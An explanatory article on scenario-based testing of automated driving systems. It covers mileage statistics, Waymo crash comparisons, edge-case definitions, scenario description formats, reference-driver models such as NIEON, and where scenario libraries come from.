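# Scenario-based testing of self-driving cars, the search for edge cases, and the risk of designing only to pass tests

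## Why driving more miles is not enough to show that a self-driving car is safe

A self-driving car steers, brakes, accelerates and watches the road without a human driver. The hardware and software that do this are called an automated driving system (ADS). An ADS performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, and no human needs to pay attention. Driver assistance features, such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, instead support a human driver, who remains responsible throughout.

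SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, describes them in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Level 2 covers widely sold driver assistance systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise. At Level 3, which is still very rare, the car drives itself in specified conditions, but someone in the driver's seat must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision within its specified conditions. The robotaxis that now carry passengers in several American cities are Level 4. Nobody has yet built a Level 5 car, which would drive itself under all conditions.

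Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the developer designed the system. One robotaxi's ODD might include the surface streets of Phoenix at any hour but exclude snow. A safety figure for an ADS therefore holds only for the ODD in which it was measured.

Developers test an automated driving system in three settings. In simulation, the driving software responds to a computer-generated road and road users. Simulated tests are cheap and harmless, and an engineer can repeat one exactly, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator's model of the world. On a closed track, a real car with real sensors and tyres encounters dummies, towed targets or hired drivers. Each run takes time to set up, so a track programme covers few situations. On public roads, the car encounters real traffic,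 and situations occur as often as they do in ordinary driving, but the tester cannot control what happens next, and a failure may injure somebody.

Serious crashes are very rare per mile. This makes it difficult to show that self-driving cars are safe by counting their crashes on the road and comparing the count with that of human drivers, although that seems the most direct method.

### The zero-failure bound

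In the best case, a fleet has driven n miles without a single event of a given kind, such as a death. If every mile carries the same small probability F of that event, independently of the other miles, the chance of a clean record over n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−nF). Statisticians usually rule out values of F that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining F solves e^(−nF) = 0.05, which gives nF = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper limit on the event rate after n clean miles is therefore about 3/n.

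In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death before anyone could claim with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, about 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

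Google had the largest record at the time, with 55 test cars that had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. That record provided almost no information about deaths, because the same rule put the upper limit on the death rate at roughly 230 per 100 million miles, some two hundred times the human rate.

A real fleet will have failures, which increase the distance it must drive to demonstrate its safety. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before putting the cars on sale.

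Critics have corrected details of these estimates without changing the scale of the problem. The blog Driverless Future argued for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This raises the distance that cars must drive without a fatality from 275 million to 291 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised the bell-curve approximation behind the larger estimates from RAND and from the companies Mobileye and Volvo, because it is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock had used that approximation only for cases with more than 30 expected failures, and the calculation for driving without any failures does not use it.

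### What robotaxi mileage now shows

Since 2016, Google's project has become Waymo, which runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The total three months earlier was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet now covers about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it drives Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in under a year and a half, but their 8.8 billion would take more than four decades.

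Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The rates below are per million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but not its deaths. Over 271 million miles, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,020 crashes with an injury, and Waymo had about 180. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the figures are about 58 and 3. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. But at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo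 had no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the human rate. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it has driven too few miles. It also leaves out freeways, where its mileage is still small. For some individual crash types, the difference is not statistically significant. For example, Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected.

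Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports required by federal rules and methods from its researchers' peer-reviewed papers. IIHS has made an independent comparison over a shorter record. Its researchers took the reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial contacts, and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. IIHS could not calculate rates for the other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

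Comparisons between robotaxi and human crash rates are easy to get wrong. A crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the benchmark, while a robotaxi's crash usually adds only one to the fleet's record. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing the fleet's rate with the first figure makes robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are, so the second kind of figure, which Waymo uses, is the right one. Empty cars may bias the comparison in the other direction, because they have no occupants to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside its car or outside, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend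 on passengers, have fallen by about as much as injuries. This response is persuasive evidence that injuries have fallen, but it does not settle exactly how much.

Robotaxi crash rates also measure the combined performance of the software and the people who assist it. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxis call on remote human staff when the software is uncertain what to do. He describes the result as a hybrid of computer and human driver.

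Still, the mileage evidence on injuries is now strong, and the pessimism of 2016 is no longer justified there. But all of this evidence came after the cars had gone into service. Waymo uses the figures to check safety in hindsight. To decide whether a new version is ready for the road, it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

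### New software and new cities

The bound of 3/n is valid only if every mile carries the same risk. A software update breaks that assumption because the new version may handle some situations better and others worse. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, arguing that smaller portions would have too little statistical power and noting that researchers studying emergency braking pool data from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the latest version. If one release drove 50 million miles, a whole quarter's total, without a death, those miles alone would only put an upper bound of about 6 per 100 million miles on its death rate, more than five times the human rate.

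Miles driven by earlier versions can still count as evidence, because successive versions have much in common, but how much they should count is a matter of judgement. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who has reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem says that assuming nothing changes gives the best possible case. The assumption is useful for exposing overoptimistic claims, because evidence that falls short even then certainly falls short in practice. The researcher and his colleagues instead ask how much a stretch of driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had from their precautions before the car went out. On that view, road miles can strengthen a safety argument but can't be its starting point.

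Moving to a new city raises the same difficulty. Human injury-crash rates in Waymo's benchmark range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the standard of comparison changes from place to place. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury in 8.6 million miles, but that record is too short to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. Dividing three by 8.6 million gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, and the human rate there is 0.22, so the record is compatible with a car somewhat worse than a human driver. The belief that the Atlanta cars are safer therefore depends on the miles driven in Phoenix and California. Relying on those miles is sensible, but it becomes riskier the more a new city differs from those places, and none of the cities in the data has appreciable snow.

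### What counts as an edge case

Engineers worry that in a new city, or after a new software release, the system will meet situations it has not learned to handle. These are usually called edge cases, a term people use in three senses that they often mix up.

In the first sense, an edge case is a rare event. Ed Olson, who heads the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball down the street. In the second sense, which comes from general engineering, an edge case is a problem that appears at the limit of what a system has to withstand, such as the heaviest rain in its ODD. This kind of edge case need not be rare, since some places have heavy rain every week.

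The third sense of "edge case" depends on the system rather than the world. Much of the software in an ADS learns from recorded examples, its training data, and Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from those data or under-represented in them. Such a case may be quite ordinary. His team once examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. The gap can also lie between conditions the system has learned. A system trained on dry roads and wet roads may have no sound basis for handling a damp one.

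How people define "edge case" affects how they judge a failure. Tech Brew remarked that robotaxis' trouble with school buses doesn't count as an edge case, since school buses are relatively common. Under Koopman's definition, it does count if the training data had few examples of school buses, regardless of how often people see them. He objects to companies that use the term to excuse an embarrassing incident. A rare situation can still kill people, and many different rare situations add up to a significant risk.

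The hardest edge cases contain only familiar objects. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good set of training data contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they combine. The clues may be small or out of sight, such as a high-visibility vest, the foot of the pole, or a construction zone round the corner.

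Near schools, the meaning of a stop sign also depends on how it is displayed. A crossing guard's paddle means stay stopped when the guard holds it out, but it means nothing when it hangs at the guard's side. The stop sign on a school bus's arm applies only when the arm is extended. A student may also be wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. A tester working through a checklist of objects could include all of these and still miss the combination that causes the failure.

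Koopman accepts that his definition has a drawback. He argues that, unless some equipment is defective, any mistake by the car shows that it has met something on which it had too little training. This makes the term hard to apply before the car makes a mistake, especially for an outsider who cannot inspect the training data. An outsider can at least see whether a situation is rare or extreme. For testing, it is best to keep all three senses and count a situation as an edge case if it is rare, extreme or missing from what the system was developed on, and the system may therefore handle it badly.

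### Choosing situations

Ordinary driving turns up edge cases slowly. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the events of interest are so improbable that most driving data carry little information about them. A car driving as well as a human would cover about 100 million miles for each fatal event, and nearly all of those miles would look alike. Similarly, Laura Major, who heads the robotaxi company Motional, said in early 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful.

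Scenario-based testing addresses this problem by letting testers create situations like the worker with the portable stop sign instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Testers write a scenario, which describes how a traffic situation unfolds over time, including the road, the other road users and the conditions. Then they put the ADS through it, usually in simulation and sometimes on a track. They can move the worker behind a parked van, change the time to dusk, and run the scenario again. An afternoon of this can cover a greater number of difficult situations than months of uneventful driving, and it can take place before the car carries any passengers.

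Testing on chosen scenarios does not provide a representative sample of driving. Road driving is slow, but it presents situations in the proportions in which they occur on those roads, so a count of crashes can be converted into a crash rate. If an ADS crashes in 10 of 1,000 difficult scenarios, the 1% failure rate depends on which scenarios were chosen. The ten failures might represent situations that arise every day or once in a billion miles. Rare-event estimation can convert such results into a crash rate by weighting each one by how often its situation occurs on the road, but only if those frequencies are known. Developers can also study a list of scenarios before the test, whereas they cannot study future road traffic in advance.

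The choice of situations can unintentionally bias the result. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and tested their own system in simulations of them. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the system does not repeat the fatal mistakes people make. But the study included only scenes in which a human had crashed, so it could not reveal situations that people handle without thinking and the software gets wrong.

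## How a driving scenario is written down and scored

To test how a car copes when another driver cuts in front of it, an engineer needs a description of the event that the safety team can read and debate, as well as a number for every speed and distance for the simulator. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, traced the conflict between these needs through ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, and proposed three levels of description. Other researchers later added a fourth.

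### From words to numbers

A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words. For example, the test car is driving along a motorway when a slower car from the next lane moves in close ahead of it. The words come from an agreed vocabulary so that experts mean the same thing by them. Replacing one term with another, such as "car" with "lorry", gives a new scenario.

A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and gives each a range. For the cut-in, the test car's speed might range from 20 to 35 metres per second (m/s), the other car's from 15 to 25 m/s, and the gap between them from 8 to 60 metres. The engineer can also state how likely each value is, or add a condition linking two quantities, such as requiring the other car to be slower than the test car.

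A concrete scenario fixes one value for each quantity. For example, the test car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the other car enters its lane at a steady 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres. Only concrete scenarios can be run, and continuous ranges contain infinitely many of them, so someone has to choose which ones to run.

The abstract level, the later addition, sits between the functional and the logical. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, attribute it to the growing complexity of the conditions that engineers had to describe, especially in cities. An abstract scenario is a set of formal constraints on how the situation may unfold over time. For the cut-in, three are enough:

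- At the start, the other car is ahead of the test car in a neighbouring lane.
- At the end, it is ahead of the test car in the same lane.
- When it changes lane, it is the slower of the two.

These constraints do not specify which side the other car comes from, how many lanes there are or whether the road bends. Any combination that satisfies the constraints counts as a cut-in, whereas a logical scenario needs an explicit parameter for each of these details. Neurohr and colleagues prove that one short formula can represent 2ⁿ different scenarios of n steps, while the size of the equivalent logical scenario grows in proportion to 2ⁿ.

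Abstract scenarios are, however, harder to turn into runs. Drawing values from ranges gives thousands of concrete scenarios in seconds. Finding one that satisfies a set of constraints can take much longer, and for some formal languages no algorithm can always do it. But a program can use the constraints to check whether a recorded drive contains a cut-in, which helps engineers collect scenarios from traffic data.

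Even a concrete scenario does not fully determine what happens in a run, because the tester does not control the test car. Neurohr and colleagues therefore distinguish the conditions that an engineer writes before the run from the movements that a computer records afterwards. If the ADS notices the other car drifting and slows to 25 m/s, the gap between the cars closes at 5 m/s instead of 10, and the run becomes easier than the engineer planned.

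### The six layers of a scene

Two speeds and a gap leave out most of what the car's sensors will detect. PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated motorway driving, sorted the rest into six layers. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) revised the layers to include city streets. The last column of the table below fills in each layer for the cut-in.

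| Layer | Typical contents | The cut-in example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, signs | Straight motorway, two lanes each way |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, guardrails, trees | Guardrail on the right |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, covered markings | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | Both cars, with their speeds and the gap |
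| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, wet or icy road | Daylight, dry road |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights, radio messages | None |

In the original motorway version, the second layer contained only signs and markings, and buildings had no explicit place. Some of the present boundaries look odd at first. For example, a traffic light belongs to layer 1, but its current colour belongs to layer 6. A falling tree is in layer 4 and moves to layer 3 once it is lying on the road.

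Engineers can use the layers to change one thing at a time, for example by repeating the cut-in on a wet road, and to decide what a test can omit. A test of software that plans the car's path can omit layers 2 and 5, but a test of software that interprets camera images needs both. The model deliberately describes only what is physically there, not how anyone ought to behave, so the standard for a pass has to come from elsewhere.

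### Scenario languages

Engineers write most of this in OpenSCENARIO, a pair of languages from the standards body ASAM. OpenSCENARIO XML describes, step by step, what each road user does and when, while a companion format, OpenDRIVE, describes the road. OpenSCENARIO XML was first built for concrete scenarios and has also accepted ranges of values since version 1.1, but according to Neurohr and colleagues the standard does not cover conditions that relate one range to another, such as the other car being slower. OpenSCENARIO also has no driver model, as *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) points out, so the simulator has to supply any realistic reaction by the other car.

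OpenSCENARIO DSL, released in 2022, works at the abstract level, where the engineer states what must happen and software works out how. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* to describe an overtaking manoeuvre in about a dozen lines. One car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane, moves out to the left and ends 5 to 10 metres ahead in the original lane. Their tool, RoadLogic, uses a logic solver to find a sequence of manoeuvres, a motion planner to turn it into paths that real cars could drive, and a monitor to check that the result still fits the description. The process takes minutes, and the researchers know of no earlier open-source tool that does it.

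Scenic is a programming language for generating random scenes. An engineer can ask for a car of any colour between 10 and 40 metres ahead in the next lane, in any weather, and add conditions that each scene must meet. The program draws scenes at random and discards those that break a condition, so it may find none if the conditions are very tight. Neurohr and colleagues class Scenic as a constraint-based language, but Bartocci and colleagues group it with languages for spelling out the execution, because its user has to specify in detail how a scenario runs.

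### Where braking stops being enough

With its numbers fixed, the cut-in becomes a short calculation. Suppose that the test car can only brake and that the ADS needs 0.75 seconds to begin. The cars approach each other at 10 m/s, so the test car uses up 7.5 metres of the gap g before it slows at all. It must then lose 10 m/s within the remaining g − 7.5 metres. Losing a speed v at a steady rate a takes a distance of v²/2a, so the braking it needs is

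a = 100 / (2(g − 7.5)) m/s².

A 30-metre gap requires ordinary braking of about 2.2 m/s². A 12-metre gap requires about 11 m/s², more than most tyres can deliver even on a dry road. If the car can brake at no more than 6 m/s², it needs a gap of at least 7.5 + 100/12, or about 15.8 metres, to avoid a collision.

Tests near this boundary reveal the most about how well a system performs. If a second ADS needs 0.85 seconds to begin braking, the extra tenth of a second adds one metre to the gap it needs, so its boundary lies at 16.8 metres. Both systems stop in time at 30 metres and crash at 12. Only a gap between 15.8 and 16.8 metres shows which one is better, because there the first system stops in time and the second crashes.

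*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo checks whether a group of test scenarios contains too many that are trivial or hopeless. Engineers run a model of a human driver through the group at several reaction times. If the failure rate does not change significantly, the group has too many such scenarios, and the engineers add other scenarios to it.

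The boundary is a good guide only if performance changes smoothly with the gap. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, warn against assuming this, because software trained to recognise objects can misclassify one after a tiny change in the image. An ADS might handle gaps of 16 and 30 metres but fail at 22, where low sun catches the other car's rear window. Waymo relies on other methods to find failures in easy situations, including simulations that replay recorded drives with new software.

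### Turning a run into a pass or a fail

A scenario becomes a test only when someone adds a criterion for passing it. Avoiding collisions is an obvious criterion but an insufficient one, because a collision may not be the test car's fault. *How to write AV scenarios (and some notes about Pegasus)*, a blog post by the scenario-testing software company Foretellix, gives the example of a car approaching a traffic light as it turns yellow. The car may stop correctly and still be hit from behind. A run without a collision doesn't prove much either, since the car may have escaped by centimetres.

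Near misses can be graded by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the cut-in, it starts at 3 seconds for a 30-metre gap and 1.2 seconds for a 12-metre gap, and the boundary corresponds to 1.58 seconds. Testers have to choose a threshold below which a run counts as dangerous, but no single threshold suits every case. If the gap closed at 20 m/s instead of 10, the same 1.58 seconds would require braking at 12 m/s² instead of 6. A car two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision but is plainly too close. Neurohr and colleagues therefore recommend combining several measures.

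Testers can also score a car on whether it obeys traffic rules, but they need to make allowances. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, sets minimum following distances. Its original text, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, requires 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. If another driver cuts in at 12 metres, the test car immediately breaks such a rule through no fault of its own, so the tester has to allow it time to drop back. Obeying a rule can even be more dangerous than breaking it. Foretellix gives the hypothetical example of a car closely followed by another as the light turns red at an almost empty junction. Stopping might carry a 50% chance of a crash, compared with 1% for driving through.

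### Reference drivers

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing the ADS with a reference driver, which is a model of how a competent human reacts. They run the model through the same scenario, and a collision by the ADS counts as a failure if the model avoids it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists an amendment that raised Regulation 157's top speed to 130 km/h, so the regulation now covers speeds like those in the cut-in example. It measures systems against a competent and careful human driver, and its guidance contains two models of such a driver. The first does nothing until the other car strays far enough from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes hard, at up to about 7.6 m/s². Real drivers often ease off before they are sure of a danger, and the second model imitates this by grading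 the danger on a continuous scale and braking in proportion.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* was the first study to compare these models with people in real emergencies. It tested both on 38 cut-ins that had nearly ended in crashes, taken from recordings of everyday driving. Neither model behaved much like the real drivers. One generally braked later than they had and crashed in some situations that they had escaped, while the other generally braked much earlier. A model that brakes late sets too low a standard, because it treats collisions that ordinary drivers avoid as acceptable.

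Waymo's reference driver model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its reaction time varies with the situation, because real traffic often has no clear moment from which to measure a reaction. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the idea behind the timing, which is that a driver expects the other car to stay in its lane and abandons that belief as surprising evidence builds up. Analysts mark when the evidence begins and when it is complete. The model's response time increases linearly with this interval, based on a line fitted to recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road. The model therefore responds faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift.

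Once it responds, the model increases its braking by 30 m/s² every second, up to a limit of 8.3 m/s². Its score is the best result from braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, whereas a human driver has to pick one. Kusano (2023) acknowledges that no real driver could match the model's constant attention either.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's ADS with the NIEON model in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Of the 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017, 72 were suitable for simulation. In 39 cases, the ADS replaced a driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. Three of these were unavoidable collisions from behind. In 20 more, the ADS avoided a collision without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. For each of the remaining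 16 conflicts, the researchers simulated NIEON's response from the speed and position that the ADS had reached.

The ADS avoided 12 of the 16 collisions (75%) and NIEON avoided 10 (62.5%). The ADS reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%. Every remaining collision involved another driver turning left across the car's path. The ADS did better mainly because it responded sooner. NIEON had not begun to react before the impact in three of its six collisions.

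A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be chance. The injury result is somewhat firmer, since the ADS had the lower risk in all six cases where either driver crashed. Waymo built the ADS, the reference driver and the simulator, although an outside firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the reconstructions.

Waymo has since applied the comparison on a much larger scale. Before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, sorted by the type of conflict and the other road user. To pass, the ADS had to do at least as well as NIEON in every group, both in collisions and in likely serious injuries, and it did. The grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. Within a group, however, the ADS can crash in scenarios where NIEON avoids a crash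 and still pass, as long as it makes up for this in other scenarios.

### Moving the pass mark

The result of such a comparison depends on how good the reference driver is. In the cut-in example, with braking still limited to 6 m/s², each extra tenth of a second of reaction time moves the boundary by one metre. Suppose an ADS hits the other car after a cut-in at 17 metres.

| Assumed reaction time | Smallest gap the reference driver survives | Verdict on a collision at 17 m |
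|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 13.3 m | Fail |
| 0.75 s | 15.8 m | Fail |
| 1.0 s | 18.3 m | Excused |
| 1.5 s | 23.3 m | Excused |

A quarter-second change in the assumed reaction time can turn the same collision from a failure into an excusable accident. The assumed braking matters too. With a 0.75-second reaction but NIEON's stronger braking, the boundary falls from 15.8 to 14.9 metres. The point from which the reaction is timed can matter more. The original text of Regulation 157 requires a system to avoid a car that cuts in only if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. It then allows 0.35 seconds after the car enters the lane before braking at 6 m/s². At the closing speed in the example, that puts the boundary at 11.8 metres.

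Waymo openly uses this freedom to give NIEON a faster response in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists than in scenarios with vehicles, because hitting a pedestrian or cyclist is more likely to cause serious harm. It plans to tighten both standards over time. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) makes the line between preventable and unpreventable collisions less abrupt by estimating the probability that a skilled, attentive driver could not have avoided the crash. The method still leaves open which driver model to use and how high that probability should be to excuse a crash.

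### Avoiding crashes and driving well

One fair criticism of the NIEON comparison is that avoiding a crash is a narrower aim than driving well. The comparison starts only after a conflict has arisen, and good drivers rarely get into one. In 20 of the 36 avoidable crashes in the Chandler study, the ADS's earlier driving prevented an emergency from developing, but the comparison gives it no credit for this. It can also miss bad driving, which is more worrying. If an ADS habitually drove too fast past parked vans, NIEON would start from the same bad position and crash too, so the ADS's score would look no worse.

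Waymo's test also does not estimate the risk that an emergency stop or swerve creates for other traffic. In the cut-in example, an ADS that braked at 8 m/s² when 3 m/s² would have been enough would pass, even with a lorry close behind.

Software that has more simulated collisions may still be judged to drive better, as happened with one update. The old version braked lightly and passed close to pedestrians who crossed in front of it. The new one braked earlier and harder but had more simulated collisions in that group of scenarios. Kusano and colleagues considered the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it because the ADS still met the standard set by NIEON.

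Waymo's main reply is that collision avoidance is only one of several checks. Kusano describes a separate assessment of "drivership", the company's term for whether the ADS behaves as a good citizen of the road. That is reasonable for a developer that carries out all the checks, but an outsider who sees only the collision score learns little about how the car drives the rest of the time.

Another defence is that collisions are easy to define, unlike good driving. Foretellix wants testers to check whether the car chose reasonably among its options, but its list of things a designer might overlook at one yellow light has seven entries. These include checking for a car close behind and remembering that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, cannot tell red from green. If the designers never thought of a situation, the car may reliably do the wrong thing in it, and a test written from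 the same specification will pass the car.

Scanlon and colleagues suggest extending the reference driver model to cover the period before the conflict, so that it chooses its own speed and distance as it approaches the parked vans or the slower car in the next lane. An ADS that had already backed off would then get credit for it, and one that arrived too fast would no longer be compared with a driver that starts at the same excessive speed.

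## Where scenario libraries come from and what they miss

Comparing an ADS with a reference driver covers only the scenarios that someone thought to run. Developers and testing bodies keep these scenarios in a scenario library, a searchable collection that they can reuse on each new version of the software. They draw the scenarios from expert analysis, crash records, recorded traffic, failures of earlier software and, most recently, language models. Each source leaves out different situations, so a library's gaps depend largely on which sources its owners used.

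### Hazard analysis by experts

Experts can write scenarios before a new system has driven at all. Many follow ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard classifies scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The goal is to leave as few unknown, hazardous scenarios as possible.

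The experts look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness in the system into dangerous behaviour. One scheme in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) sorts them into five groups: the environment, the infrastructure, interference with communications, other road users, and the car's own perception and manoeuvres. A more formal method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, works from the top down to find control actions that could cause harm, such as braking too late. It can produce very many scenarios, but *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) points out that few are edge cases.

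Scenario libraries written by experts are limited by what the experts can imagine. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, warned that track tests and simulations cover only what engineers have thought of. His team gives the example of a perception system that had trouble with yellow clothing, a failure few experts would have listed in advance.

### Crash records

Crash databases show which situations have hurt people. Researchers have used databases from the United States, Germany, China and South Korea, according to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). An analyst uses the road layout, the vehicles' movements and the point of impact in a report to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

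Kusano and colleagues note that police reports and later investigations contain little information about how the vehicles moved in the seconds before a crash, and that some types of collision are under-reported. They therefore add data from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit ordinary people's cars with cameras and sensors and record near-crashes as well as crashes. Like the Chandler reconstructions, crash records and naturalistic studies leave out mistakes that only software makes.

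Companies in the United States must also report crashes of their automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started with 2,295 of these reports and dropped 384 whose written accounts were redacted. They then kept only crashes in which each vehicle was going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. That left 235 crashes, about a tenth of the original set. They excluded the rest for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the crashes were.

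The remaining crashes were unevenly spread across the researchers' 25 possible combinations of road type, vehicle movements and roadworks. Only 14 combinations occurred, and one of them, two vehicles going straight at an intersection without roadworks, accounted for 104 of the 235 crashes. Only nine crashes involved roadworks.

### Recorded traffic

Recordings of ordinary driving are much more plentiful and show how often each situation occurs. A program searches the recorded positions and speeds for patterns, such as a car crossing a lane marking close ahead of another. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) applied this method to highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. It treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the test car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in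 ten categories.

Developers can filter out uneventful driving, but the filter adds its own bias. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) used 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of self-driving cars. Its method selects scenes using signals such as sharp deceleration or a short distance to a collision. A car that never detects a pedestrian may pass close by without braking, so this kind of filter could miss one of the most important failures in the log.

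Someone also has to label the scenes. Yildiz and colleagues sorted theirs into 68 conflict types taken from a large American naturalistic driving study. Labelling a scene by hand takes 10 to 15 minutes, so they trained a model that interprets images and text to do most of the labelling. They compared its labels on 2,000 scenes with those from a largely automated tool that experts had designed, and about a quarter of the scenes had at least one label that differed. SCOUT, a smaller model trained to imitate the first, takes about 7 seconds per scene instead of 69 but is slightly less accurate. A mislabelled scene can hide a rare situation in the library or add one that never happened.

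### Failures of earlier software

Developers learn most directly about their own system's weaknesses from test drives with a human behind the wheel. When the driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo does this after its test drivers disengage the system. If the simulated car hits something, the engineers have a new scenario from real traffic that the software would have failed.

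This source misses any danger that the test driver doesn't notice. The simulated outcome also depends on how the engineers assume other road users would have reacted. And because developers use these cases to fix the software, later good results on the same cases are weaker evidence of how the software will handle new situations.

### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can turn written crash reports into simulations. Parashar and Fan grouped their 235 crashes into 20 clusters and used GPT-5.2 to produce one scenario for each. GPT-5.2 first rewrote the account to suit the simulator, then converted it into a road layout, speeds and distances, and finally adjusted the numbers to bring the vehicles closer together. They tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule-based driver, not a commercial ADS.

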